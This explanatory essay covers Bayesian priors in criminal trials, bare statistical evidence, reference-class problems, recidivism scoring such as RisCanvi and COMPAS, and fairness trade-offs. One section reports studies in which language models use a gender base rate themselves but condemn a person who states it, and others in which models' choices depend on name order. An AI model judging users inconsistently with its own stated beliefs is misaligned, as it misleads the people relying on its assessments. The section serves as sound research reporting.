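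A third reading protects the defendant through the threshold for conviction. Some readers of Laudan's post took this view, leaving the prior alone and requiring a posterior of 95 or 99 per cent. Under the cost rule set out earlier, the special badness of a wrongful conviction belongs in the threshold. This works only if the prior is below the threshold, since otherwise the juror would convict before hearing any evidence. Mario Günther objects in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (2026) that infinitely many priors meet this condition, and he proposes a way of choosing one.

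### Being on trial as evidence of guilt

Dahlman (2016), in *Prior Probability and the Presumption of Innocence*, argues that a prior based only on facts, such as the real frequency of guilt among defendants, violates the presumption of innocence. Such a prior must take account of the fact that prosecutors don't select defendants at random. Laudan puts the conviction rate at trial at roughly 80 per cent and infers that most defendants are guilty. A juror who started at 80 per cent would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 2.25 to reach 90. A judge who takes reasonable doubt to end at 75 per cent would be past the threshold for conviction before hearing the first witness. As one of Laudan's readers noted, this prior would also count the same evidence twice, because the authorities brought the charge on the strength of evidence that the jury is about to hear.

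A prior based on suspicion also affects incentives. Posner measures deterrence by the gap between the probability of punishment for the guilty and for the innocent, multiplied by the sentence. If courts readily convict people with criminal records whether or not they committed the new crime, the gap narrows, and those people gain less by obeying the law. The prospect of being convicted more readily in future may deter others from a first offence, and Posner can only guess which effect is larger.

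The statistician Dennis Lindley and others suggested that the starting probability of guilt should be one divided by the number of people who could have committed the crime. This takes account of opportunity and ignores the prosecutor's suspicions. Dahlman objects that this method treats defendants unequally, since someone accused in a village starts out more suspect than someone accused in a city. Courts also rarely know the number well enough. Dahlman would fix the number by convention, for instance at 100, so that every defendant starts at 1 per cent.

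A fixed prior treats everyone alike at the start, but it isn't an estimate of anything, so the posterior will generally be wrong. If only three people could have committed a crime, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 makes the defendant 98 per cent likely to be guilty, but the conventional prior of 1 per cent gives only 50. Overstating the probability is a worse error. In 2008 a search of 338,000 DNA profiles led police to John Puckett, whose profile matched traces from a 1972 rape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) reports that such a profile should occur in about one white man in 1.1 million, and that a defence expert called the rest of the evidence slim. With a prior of 1 per cent, the match gives a probability above 99.9 per cent that Puckett left the traces. If a million men could have left them, the probability is about 52 per cent, before allowing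 for the men whom the search ruled out.

The defence expert in that case proposed instead multiplying the match probability by the size of the database. The result was about one in three, which made the match look like weak evidence. But that figure is roughly the chance that a search of so many innocent people would turn up at least one match. The chance that this particular man would match by accident is still one in 1.1 million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports work showing that a match found by searching a database is, if anything, slightly stronger evidence than a match from testing a single suspect, because the search excludes everyone else in the database. Such a case is weak because nothing else points to the defendant, and the prior should reflect that.

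Günther derives the prior from the threshold. A judge who convicts above a probability of θ should start at 1 − θ, so that a more demanding standard also means a lower starting point. By the cost rule, if a false conviction is s times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is s/(s + 1). The prior is then 1/(s + 1), and the judge should convict when:

**likelihood ratio > s²**

If, for illustration, three years in prison count as one unit of severity (s), a murder charge carrying 30 years has s = 10, which gives a conviction threshold of 91 per cent, a prior probability of guilt of 9 per cent and a required likelihood ratio of 100. Shoplifting, with a maximum of four years and a fine, has s of about 1.35, so a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 is enough to convict.

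Günther offers these numbers only as a proof of concept, but they show a problem with the method. It counts the badness of a false conviction twice, first in the threshold, where it belongs, and again in the prior, which is why the factor is squared. For minor offences the double counting also gives little protection, since the defendant starts with a 43 per cent probability of guilt and can be convicted on evidence less than twice as probable under guilt as under innocence.

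| Where the judge starts | Prior | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction rate at trial, from Laudan's figure | 80% | 2.25 |
| Even odds (Posner) | 50% | 9 |
| One minus the threshold (Günther) | 10% | 81 |
| Fixed at one in 100 (Dahlman) | 1% | 891 |
| One of 10,000 possible culprits | 0.01% | 89,991 |
| Zero (the reading considered in *Skipper*) | 0% | No evidence is enough |

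Starting from the conviction rate abandons the presumption of innocence, and starting from the number of possible culprits treats defendants unequally. The conventional figures sacrifice accuracy. Even odds do too, and they offer the defendant little protection in return.

A court can sometimes avoid choosing an exact prior. In the paternity case *State v. Boyd* (1983), an expert's figures implied that a random man had one chance in 1,121 of matching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that any prior above about 0.8 per cent then gives a probability of paternity above 90 per cent. A court could be confident that the true prior was higher than that without deciding what it was. This check, called sensitivity analysis, works when the evidence is very strong. It fails for evidence like a flag from the content detector described earlier, which gives a probability of 15 per cent at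 one prior and 95 per cent at another.

Small disagreements about the prior matter less than the literature sometimes implies. Günther gives an example in which lowering the prior from 13 to 12 per cent lowers the posterior from 91 to 84 per cent and reverses the verdict. But the example holds the overall probability of the evidence fixed, which makes the evidence weaker for the judge with the lower prior, reducing the likelihood ratio from about 68 to under 40. If both judges use a likelihood ratio of 68, the second reaches 90.2 per cent and also convicts. The priors in the table differ by much more, with the non-zero ones ranging from one in 10,000 to four in five.

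### Does the starting number constrain anyone?

*On Rational Jurisprudence* argues that the dispute has less substance than either side supposes. It describes a juror by a rule that assigns a verdict to every possible body of testimony. The juror must acquit after hearing nothing and convict on at least one body of testimony. The paper proves that for any threshold between 50 and 100 per cent, every such juror votes exactly like some Bayesian who starts at even odds and convicts on reaching that threshold.

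For a conviction threshold of, say, 90 per cent, the proof sorts all possible bodies of testimony into those on which the juror convicts and those on which the juror acquits. It then constructs a Bayesian who thinks each group equally likely to come up, and who would put guilt at 90 per cent after any testimony from the first group and 10 per cent after any from the second. This Bayesian's prior probability of guilt is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, as Posner recommends, and the Bayesian agrees with the juror on every verdict. The construction works even for a juror who convicts whenever at least two witnesses testify, no matter what they say.

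The trick works because the imaginary Bayesian juror is free to invent likelihood ratios, such as a ratio of 9 for the testimony of two witnesses who discuss the weather. Requiring likelihood ratios to be reasonable would rule this juror out. The paper rejects that requirement, partly on the grounds that someone whose prior is p can never assign a likelihood ratio above 1/p. But that limit applies to the probability of the evidence given guilt divided by its overall probability. The likelihood ratio used in forensic science divides the probability of the evidence given guilt by its probability given innocence, and it has no upper limit.

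The theorem therefore matters most for ordinary testimony, where nobody has measured how often witnesses would say the same thing about an innocent person. Where someone has measured the error rates, as with a drug test or an automated detector, the likelihood ratio can't be chosen freely, so the prior does constrain the verdict. The theorem also means that psychologists can't infer jurors' priors from verdicts alone, because any non-trivial pattern of verdicts is compatible with even odds. They have to ask mock jurors for a probability of guilt before the evidence begins, or control how strong the evidence is.

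### When even odds are defensible

Friedman accepts even odds where the alternatives are symmetrical, as with a disk that is red on one side and blue on the other. Some disputes come close to this, as when two drivers collide at a crossroads, each says the other ran the red light, and the judge knows nothing else about either. If exactly one of them is lying, whatever the judge believes about the first driver applies equally to the second, so the structure of the case supports estimating a 50% probability of fault for each driver.

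Symmetry between two parties justifies even odds only if exactly one of them is at fault. If both or neither may be to blame, symmetry requires only that they have the same probability of fault, which could be 20 per cent each or 80. The symmetry also breaks once the judge learns something that distinguishes the parties, such as which of them brought the complaint. A criminal trial lacks it from the start, because if the defendant is innocent, the culprit is usually one of many other people.

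The other defence rests on George Priest and Benjamin Klein's 1984 theory of which disputes reach a court. Suppose a plaintiff would win $100,000 and each side would spend $20,000 on a trial. Both do better by settling unless the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate by more than 40 percentage points. Well-informed parties rarely disagree that much about a clear case, but they can when a case is close to the line between winning and losing, where a small difference in reading the evidence changes the predicted result. The cases that go to trial should therefore be close ones, and plaintiffs should win about half of them, whatever the share of defendants at fault among all disputes.

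The evidence for this theory is mixed. Plaintiffs have won about half of American civil trials overall, as the theory predicts. But rates differ widely by type of case, and patients who sue doctors lose most of the malpractice cases that reach a verdict. The theory assumes that both sides have equally good information and equal amounts at stake. The economist Steven Shavell later showed that when one side knows more than the other, any rate of plaintiff victory is possible. Criminal trials fit the prediction badly if Laudan's figure of roughly 80 per cent is right. Prosecutors can drop weak cases, and a defendant facing prison has far more to lose than the prosecutor does.

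Where the theory holds, it supports even odds only because the real frequency happens to be one half. The prior then relies on the fact that the case came to trial, which jurors must ignore under the presumption of innocence. The theory also does not apply to systems that judge everyone. Parties to a lawsuit filter out the easy cases before a judge sees them, but a moderation system scans every post on a platform, and nearly all are easy cases with nobody at fault.

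### Choosing the lower risk when models disagree

Doubt can also come from the choice of model. Several prediction models may be equally accurate overall but disagree about an individual, whose outcome then depends on which model an official happened to adopt. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, propose settling such disagreements in the person's favour. They cite *favor rei*, the principle that a court resolves doubt in favour of the defendant.

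Singh and Castillo studied RisCanvi, a scoring system that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to inform decisions on parole and conditions of imprisonment. It rates prisoners as low, medium or high risk from 43 features, some fixed, such as age at first offence, and some changeable, such as education. With researchers at the Catalan justice department, they turned the legal definition of reoffending into an algorithm and applied it to 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. They counted people as reoffenders if they returned to prison under a new sentence within five years.

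They then trained simple scoring models on the earlier releases and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019, 29 per cent of whom reoffended. They searched for models that were nearly as good as the best one and had similar error rates across groups, and found 78. These models weighted the features quite differently, but any two agreed on 91 per cent of people on average. All 78 agreed on nearly 70 per cent, and the disagreements mostly involved people close to the cut-off. They propose giving each person the lowest score that any of the 78 models assigns, so someone counts as a likely reoffender only if every model classifies them as one.

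The table applies the error rates from the test to 1,000 released prisoners, of whom 290 reoffend. It compares the policy with RisCanvi, with a single scoring model, and with CatBoost, a more complex method that an outside audit had recommended.

| Method | People wrongly labelled reoffenders | Reoffenders missed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 37 | 244 | 71.5% |
| CatBoost | 331 | 35 | 63.6% |
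| Single scoring model | 305 | 49 | 64.6% |
| Lowest risk in the pool | 197 | 90 | 71.2% |

The policy wrongly labels 108 fewer people as reoffenders than the single model does, but it misses 41 more people who do reoffend. This is worthwhile if missing a reoffender is less than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly labelling someone. Singh and Castillo acknowledge the harm to public safety and point out that RisCanvi, the system now in use, misses far more reoffenders. RisCanvi's accuracy is high mainly because it labels very few people as reoffenders.

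Much of the gain probably comes from correcting the prior. The training method gave reoffenders and non-reoffenders equal total weight, though fewer than a third of the people in the test reoffended. Like training on balanced data, this amounts to starting at even odds, so almost any rule that flags fewer people will improve accuracy. Consistent with this, accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points over the single model, while balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for the two classes and so ignores how common each is, rose only from 70.0 to 70.6 per cent. Singh and Castillo attribute part of the gain to most people not reoffending. They compared the policy with combining the models, picking one at random and taking the highest score. A higher cut-off on a single model would be a more direct way to flag fewer people.

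A higher cut-off would not answer the complaint about arbitrariness, though. In a press release from TU Wien, published by the German science news service idw as *Im Zweifel für das geringere Risiko* (2026), Singh says it would be hard to justify giving someone a higher score only because chance had picked one of several equally good models. Prisoners usually can't see the scoring rule, so they can't show that another valid model would have given them a lower score. The policy gives them the benefit of such a model automatically. But how lenient it is depends on how many models the developer collects. Adding a model to the pool can lower a person's score but never raise it, so whoever decides when to stop searching also sets the threshold.

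Even under the lowest-risk policy, a label is weak evidence. It is about 2.5 times as common among people who go on to reoffend as among people who don't. The actual rate of reoffending is 29 per cent, so a labelled person has about an even chance of reoffending. A parole officer who started at even odds would put that chance at 71 per cent.

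## Is it fair to judge one person by how often others are at fault?

Even an accurate base rate is drawn from other people's conduct. A parole officer learns from RisCanvi's label how often prisoners with similar features have returned to prison, and applies that figure to one prisoner who may never return. Lawyers and philosophers use invented cases to test whether this is fair. In these cases, statistics make guilt very probable, but nothing else connects the person to the act.

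The law professor Charles Nesson imagined 25 prisoners in a closed yard. Twenty-four of them kill a guard together while the other hides in a shed, and nobody can tell which one hid. Each prisoner is 96 per cent likely to be guilty, above the 75 to 95 per cent that judges usually attach to "beyond a reasonable doubt". Nesson argued that such a case should never reach a jury without evidence about the particular defendant. In *Veridical Verdicts* (1990), Koehler and Shaviro answer that convicting all 25 would produce 24 correct verdicts and one mistake. They accept that a court may have good reasons to exclude such statistics, but argue that excluding them leads to more wrong verdicts.

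Many people share Nesson's reluctance. *A Likelihood Story* (Sullivan 2019) describes experiments in which the psychologist Gary Wells told people that a bus had forced a driver off the road. Some learned that one company owned 80 per cent of the buses that could have been involved. Others learned that a logbook that was right 80 per cent of the time showed one of the company's buses on that road just before the crash. Both groups thought the company equally likely to be responsible, but only the second often held it liable. The philosopher Ross notes that psychologists call this the Wells effect. It differs from base-rate neglect because the first group used the base rate to reach a probability and then declined to act on it.

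### What a bare statistic lacks

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that such statistics lack a causal link to the particular case. In her example, a taxi drives Mrs Smith off the road at night, and six in ten of the cabs in town belong to the Red Cab company. Neither that share nor the accident caused the other. A witness who saw a red cab would supply a causal link, because the cab's colour would explain what the witness saw. News that Red Cab's drivers had been at a drunken party that evening would also supply one, because the party would help explain the crash. Statistics can have a causal link too. If an employer's workforce differs sharply in race from the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both that gap and the rejection of a particular applicant.

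The account fits the way people treat base rates. In Tversky and Kahneman's taxi problem, people gave the base rate more weight when it seemed to explain something about the drivers. The account is weaker as a justification. Thomson concedes that eyewitnesses can be less reliable than statistics, and finds it very hard to say why a causal link should matter if it doesn't make guilt more probable. According to class notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, her answer is that the link provides a kind of guarantee that a correct verdict is not correct by luck. But a witness who misjudges the colour of a cab in the dark can still name the right company by luck. Her test also admits evidence that American courts generally exclude. A violent temper would explain both a defendant's earlier assaults and the present one, so the earlier assaults would count as evidence about this defendant's act.

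The philosophers David Enoch and Levi Spectre and the legal scholar Talia Fisher object instead that a belief in guilt based on bare statistics is insensitive to the truth, because the judge would hold it even if the defendant were innocent. If a particular prisoner had hidden in the shed, the judge would still have put that prisoner's guilt at 96 per cent, whereas a witness would probably have said something else. This is a real difference between the two kinds of evidence, but it doesn't explain why a court should care. A court that accepts the logbook and rejects the statistics from the yard prefers a verdict that is wrong one time in five to one that is wrong one time in 25.

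Enoch, Spectre and Fisher object to convicting on bare statistics because of the effect on incentives. If the court convicts everyone in the yard, a prisoner who hides gets the same sentence as the killers, so he has no reason to hide. Dahlman makes a similar point, which agrees with Kaplow's result that punishment deters a harmful act only to the extent that committing it makes the evidence against a person more probable. This is a good argument against a general practice of convicting on bare statistics, but it explains less convincingly why such a conviction is unfair to the individual. If the yard were a single incident that nobody else would ever hear of, the verdict would affect no one's incentives, and convicting a prisoner picked at random would still seem wrong.

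Courts do not consistently reject bare statistics either. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025) notes that such statistics are thought sufficient in toxic torts, lawsuits over harm from substances such as chemicals or drugs. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), several companies had sold the drug that caused a woman's cancer, and nobody could tell which one had supplied it. The California court used the companies' market shares to assign liability. The causal and sensitivity explanations both count against that result. The incentive explanation fits it better, since a company that pays according to its market share pays roughly for the harm its product does.

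Another objection to all three explanations is that evidence about an individual is statistical too. The logbook's 80 per cent is the share of its other entries that were right. Jurors who trust a confident witness rely on how often confident witnesses have been right before. Koehler and Shaviro attribute the difference to presentation, since all evidence carries a risk of error but statistics make the risk explicit. That is mostly right, but there is another difference. The bus company would own 80 per cent of the buses whether or not it caused the crash, whereas an accurate logbook would probably have shown no company bus on the road if the company had not caused it.

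### Does more at stake call for more evidence?

Other philosophers think the belief itself can be wrong. According to a view called moral encroachment, the worse it would be morally to be mistaken about someone, the more evidence is needed to believe something about them. A guest at a club who takes a Black member for a waiter, because most of the Black people in the building are waiters, may be right about the proportion and still do something wrong. Rima Basu holds that a belief can wrong a person even if nobody acts on it. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger argues that someone who accepts a racial generalisation about an individual treats the question as settled when the evidence is too weak, given the harm a mistake would do. Sarah Moss argues that we also have a duty to keep in mind that the individual may be an exception.

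High stakes cannot explain why people accept a witness's testimony but refuse a head count at the same probability of guilt, because a wrongful murder conviction does the same harm to an innocent prisoner either way. If high stakes only raise the probability required to convict, a large enough prison yard will meet the requirement. With 1,000 prisoners and 999 killers, each is 99.9 per cent likely to be guilty. Moss can reply that a statistic never rules out the possibility that the defendant is the exception, but neither does a witness with a known error rate, who may be wrong about this defendant.

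Bolinger has also suggested that probabilities from bare statistics are too easily overturned. Suppose someone testifies to having seen one of Nesson's prisoners in the shed, and this testimony is 50 times as likely if the prisoner is innocent as if he is guilty. The probability of guilt falls from 96 to 32 per cent. But the testimony would lower the probability just as much in any case that stood at 96 per cent, including one built on fingerprints and confessions. Cases differ in how likely such testimony is to turn up, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that in these puzzles there is none to be found.

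Moral encroachment is more persuasive as a claim about verdicts than about probabilities. Like the rights and harms discussed earlier, the harm of ruining an innocent person is a reason to raise the threshold for a verdict of fault, not to report a lower probability of fault.

### One person, several base rates

In the yard example, there is only one obvious group to count. Real people belong to many groups, and the rate of fault can differ widely between them, which creates the reference class problem.

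Suppose a week-old account posts a comment in a gardening group, and the detector described earlier, whose flags have a likelihood ratio of 18, flags it. On this platform, 10 per cent of posts from new accounts break the rules, but only 0.1 per cent of posts in gardening groups do. Both base rates are accurate, but the writer is 67 per cent likely to have broken a rule if judged by the first and 1.8 per cent likely if judged by the second.

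The usual advice, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Here that would be new accounts in gardening groups, but the platform may have seen only a few dozen such posts, too few to estimate a small rate. It could instead combine the two rates by assuming that new accounts make up the same share of posts in gardening groups as elsewhere, both among posts that break the rules and among posts that don't. If 1 per cent of all posts break the rules, the combined base rate is about 1.1 per cent, and a flagged post then has a 17 per cent chance of breaking them. The assumption could easily be wrong, because spammers may open new accounts specifically to post in quiet groups.

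Koehler and Shaviro conclude that no single base rate is the relevant one, though some are more informative than others, and that a judge should still use the best figure available, however broad. A judge who refuses to choose a reference class is in effect assuming even odds, which is usually a worse guess. For example, someone who ignores the share of Green and Blue cabs in a city because it is not a share of accidents is assuming that the two companies are equally likely to be responsible.

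The choice of comparison group can decide the length of a prison sentence. In December 1991 officers at New York's JFK airport arrested Charles Shonubi with 427.4 grams of heroin in 103 balloons he had swallowed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, prosecutors estimated what he had carried on seven earlier trips from the amounts found on 117 other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport. Their expert calculated a 99 per cent chance that the total was at least 2,090.2 grams. Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and comparing him with other toll collectors would not have suggested anything like that amount. The smugglers were plainly the more informative group, but another expert objected that beginners may carry less than experienced smugglers, and the data did not record how many trips each person had made. The appeal court wanted specific evidence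 of what Shonubi himself had done.

A judge could always pick the reference class that favours the accused, much as Singh and Castillo would pick the lowest of several risk scores, but this can discard good evidence. If a DNA profile occurs in one person in 10 in one population and one in 100 million in another, a court that always assumes the first population will treat a nearly conclusive match as almost worthless. Dahlman suggests asking whether a class is homogeneous, whether it is robust, and whether its use puts its members at an unfair disadvantage. The last test is moral, and a class can fail it even if it is statistically informative.

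### Leaving population averages out

Sullivan proposes that fact-finders stop using population averages and instead compare how probable the evidence is under each side's account. They would find against the defendant when the ratio of those probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, passes a fixed number. That number is 1 for the ordinary civil standard, between 1 and 10 for the stricter "clear and convincing" standard, and at least 10 for criminal guilt.

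The aim is to hold everyone to the same standard. Under Bayes' rule with a threshold of 90 per cent, raising a group's base rate from 1 to 4 per cent cuts the likelihood ratio needed to convict its members from 891 to 216, so its innocent members are more likely to be convicted. Sullivan cites *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), in which a juror told the others that nine in ten Mexican men were guilty of being aggressive towards women and girls. Someone who starts at 90 per cent needs no evidence to reach that threshold. An accurate figure would have corrected that juror, but Sullivan would exclude accurate figures too, because courts punish people for what they did and not for a tendency.

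Sullivan's main test is a puzzle by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen. A thousand people watch a rodeo, and the till shows that only 499 paid. A spectator picked at random is 50.1 per cent likely not to have paid, which is enough for civil liability. Sullivan says the till would look the same whichever spectator was in court, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the organisers lose. He accepts that they would also lose if only one of the thousand had paid. But if only one person had *not* paid, and a ticket agent testified that she thought she saw the defendant jump the gate, her testimony alone would be enough for the organisers to win.

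If the agent is right 80 per cent of the time, her testimony has a likelihood ratio of 4. With one gatecrasher in a thousand, a defendant she identifies is about 0.4 per cent likely to have jumped the gate. It is hard to accept a rule that holds this person liable but lets off someone who is 99.9 per cent likely to have done so. The danger grows when a system judges everyone. An automated agent with the same accuracy, screening the whole crowd of a thousand, would find against about 200 people who had paid.

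Sullivan rejects starting judges at even odds, partly because assuming 50 per cent on several charges at once has implausible consequences, as it did with the ten keyholders. But when there are only two possible accounts, his rule gives the same verdicts as starting at even odds with a threshold of one half in civil cases and about 91 per cent in criminal ones, and differs only in that his judge doesn't state a probability.

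The rule also depends on the line between evidence and background, which can move. Suppose the organisers had expected 95 per cent of spectators to pay, each independently of the others. Before the till is counted, the odds that a given spectator got in without paying are 1 to 19. Finding only 499 payments is about 19 times as probable if that spectator did not pay as if they did, so the odds rise to just over 1, or 50.1 per cent. The probability is the same as before, but the till now counts as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 19, and the organisers win. Dahlman has also argued that bare statistics can have a likelihood ratio well above 1. Sullivan admits that his theory gives no way to decide how to frame a question. If a driver blames sudden brake failure, the rarity of such failures is background to the question of whether the brakes failed, but evidence on whether the driver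 was careless.

He also concedes that the approach fits predictions badly, so it offers little guidance on pretrial or parole scores.

### Language models that use a base rate and condemn it

Two studies have examined how language models handle the conflict between accuracy and fairness to the individual. In one, Vitali and Banaji repeated experiments that Cao and colleagues had run on people in 2019. In the first pilot, raters read about a man and a woman who have both performed surgery, and a "Person X" who says the man is more likely to be a doctor. They scored that opinion from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence, with 4 as neutral. The average score was 2.28 from people, 1.81 from GPT-4o and 1.00 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

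The second pilot replaced surgery with carving a pig, putting out a fire or pouring concrete. People were now nearly neutral, with averages between 3.48 and 3.82. GPT-4o's averages ranged from 2.50 to 3.58 and Claude's from 1.06 to 2.39. In the third pilot, each model had hypothetical money to share. Claude gave 15 cents to a Person X who said the man and woman were equally likely to be doctors, and nothing to one who said the man was more likely. GPT-4o gave them 15 and 14 cents respectively.

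The two main studies asked the models for their own probabilities. The first used the doctor-and-nurse problem described earlier. Before learning who had performed surgery, Claude typically put the chance that the man was the doctor at about 67 per cent and GPT-4o at 73. In the second, the models estimated which of two people was a pilot and which a flight attendant, answered some unrelated questions, and then judged Person X's opinion about the surgeons, all in one conversation. Across 840 conversations with each model, the median rating on every scale was 2 from GPT-4o and 1 from Claude, compared with 3 to 4 from people.

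The word "hypocrisy", which Vitali and Banaji use for this, fits only part of the evidence. In the first pilot, both models had answered "equally likely" all 210 times, so they were condemning an opinion they did not share. In the doctor-and-nurse problem, the models almost always assumed that nurses never perform surgery. On that assumption, anyone who has performed surgery is a doctor, the man and the woman are equally likely to be doctors, and Person X is mistaken.

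The firefighter version in the second pilot is better evidence. Claude agreed in 61 per cent of trials that the man was more likely to be a firefighter, yet its average mark for Person X was 2.39. Even if every reply that disagreed gave the lowest mark, those that agreed must have averaged below 3.3, which is still negative, so Claude condemned an opinion it had just endorsed. A user who asked Claude whether a colleague's use of a base rate was reasonable could have got a harsh answer, even though Claude used the same base rate itself.

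### Who is likely to be chosen, and who should be

Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, tested six newer models on 697 pairs of people who differ only in characteristics such as race, gender, class or age. The pairs cover hiring, housing, education, customer service, content moderation and criminal justice. For each pair, the researchers asked the model who was likely to get the better outcome and who should get it. The separation score is the share of "should" answers that treat the two people alike minus the share of "likely" answers that do. It is close to 1 when a model almost always predicts unequal outcomes and almost always says the outcomes should be equal.

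| Model | Equal answers in criminal justice, "likely" | Equal answers in criminal justice, "should" | Separation score, all six areas | Score without the instruction to pick one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24% | 100% | +0.55 | +0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% | 100% | +0.52 | +0.76 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4% | 100% | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 38% | 98% | +0.42 | +0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 100% | +0.06 | +0.13 |
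| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | −0.14 | +0.02 |

The last column matters because 255 of the "should" questions, including all those on hiring and housing, ended with an instruction to select one candidate, which pushes a model away from equal treatment. GPT-5.5 predicted an equal outcome for every hiring pair but picked one candidate in 66 of the 150 when told to choose, which is why its score is negative.

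Bhargava and colleagues did not compare the predictions with real outcomes, so a high score does not mean that the predictions are right. GPT-5.5 did not predict any difference, which could be caution or a poor forecast where discrimination is common. The "should" results in criminal justice are reassuring, but they come from the easiest case, in which the facts about the two defendants are identical. They don't show whether a group's rate of offending affects how a model interprets ambiguous evidence. The "likely" question is about how decision-makers treat people, so a model can answer it well without estimating how often members of a group are at fault.

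When the models had to choose, the order of the names often mattered more than who the people were. Bhargava and colleagues scored each model's choices from +1 (always the candidate from the historically privileged group) to −1 (always the other). In hiring, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.68 with the privileged candidate listed first and −0.91 with the order reversed. Half the difference between the two scores, 0.80, measures the preference for whoever is listed first, and their average, −0.11, shows a slight lean towards the less privileged candidate. All six models preferred the first name in hiring, by between 0.42 and 0.80, and leaned towards the less privileged candidate once the order was averaged out. Testing Sonnet only with the privileged candidate first would have given the wrong sign, so anyone who asks a model to choose between two people should ask in both orders.

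## When groups differ in recorded fault: calibration against equal error rates

When records show more fault in one group than in another, no realistic risk score can treat the two groups equally by every reasonable measure. The problem led to a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool from Northpointe (renamed Equivant in 2017) that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. The scores are based on answers to 137 questions, none of them about race, taken from the defendant or from criminal records.

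### ProPublica's finding and Northpointe's reply

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), published by the news organisation ProPublica, compared two people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, who is Black, was 18 when she and a friend tried to ride off on a child's bicycle and scooter, worth $80 together. She had a juvenile record of misdemeanours, and COMPAS gave her a high-risk score of 8. Vernon Prater, who is white, had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery when police arrested him for shoplifting tools worth $86.35. He got a low-risk score of 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

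Two cases prove little, so the reporters obtained the scores of thousands of people whom the county had assessed before trial in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they matched scores to court records, counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and treated every score from 5 to 10 as "higher risk". The table gives the results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, including some figures calculated from ProPublica's counts.

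| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision of the label | 63% | 59% |
| Likelihood ratio of the label | 1.61 | 2.23 |

Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled higher risk, and among those who were, white defendants were much more likely to have had a low score. ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and the same later conduct. That comparison is weaker evidence of bias, because the COMPAS questionnaire also covers topics such as employment, housing and friends' criminal behaviour, which ProPublica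 did not adjust for.

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. Black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to be rearrested, and the higher-risk label was right about equally often for both groups. Other researchers confirmed the finding about scores. Having similar rearrest rates across groups at each score is sometimes called weak calibration. It falls short of full calibration because COMPAS scores are ranks, not probabilities, so a score of 8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of rearrest.

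The two sides counted the same mistakes but divided them by different totals, which even reference works confuse. The false positive rate is usually the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the number who were not rearrested, flagged or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* instead defines it as the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly. By that definition, the rate was 37 per cent for Black defendants and 41 per cent for white defendants, which does not show the disparity ProPublica reported.

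Critics also objected that ProPublica had set the cut-off too low, but the gap in error rates remains at a higher cut-off. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, adds that a higher cut-off fits badly with published estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as costly as a false alarm. Under the cost rule described earlier, those estimates imply a threshold at a 28 per cent chance of reoffending or lower. In ProPublica's data, 29 per cent of white defendants and 35 per cent of Black defendants with low scores were rearrested. If courts applied the estimates literally, they would treat even the average low scorer as high risk.

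Officials kept using such tools after the criticism. In 2016, judges in nine states received risk scores at sentencing, according to Angwin and colleagues. Many US states and localities use COMPAS for bail, sentencing and parole, according to a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that discusses work from 2025 but gives no number of jurisdictions. Officials also still use the PSA and RisCanvi.

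### Why equal precision makes error rates unequal

Chouldechova showed that ProPublica's finding follows from Northpointe's defence once the base rates differ. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for precision, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. The share of the group whom the tool flags correctly is p × (1 − FNR). For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by 1 − p, the share of people not at fault, gives:

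**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

This is Bayes' rule rearranged, so it applies to any method of flagging people, including a judge's hunch. Suppose 50 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another reoffend, and in both groups the tool has a precision of 70 per cent and misses 30 per cent of reoffenders. In 1,000 people from the first group, it correctly flags 350 of the 500 reoffenders. At that precision, it must also wrongly flag 150 of the 500 others, or 30 per cent. In 1,000 people from the second group, it correctly flags 210 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 90 of the 700 others, or about 13 per cent.

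The tool could lower the first group's false positive rate to 13 per cent without losing precision, but only by missing 70 per cent of that group's reoffenders instead of 30. If precision is held fixed, either the false positive rate or the false negative rate has to differ between the groups.

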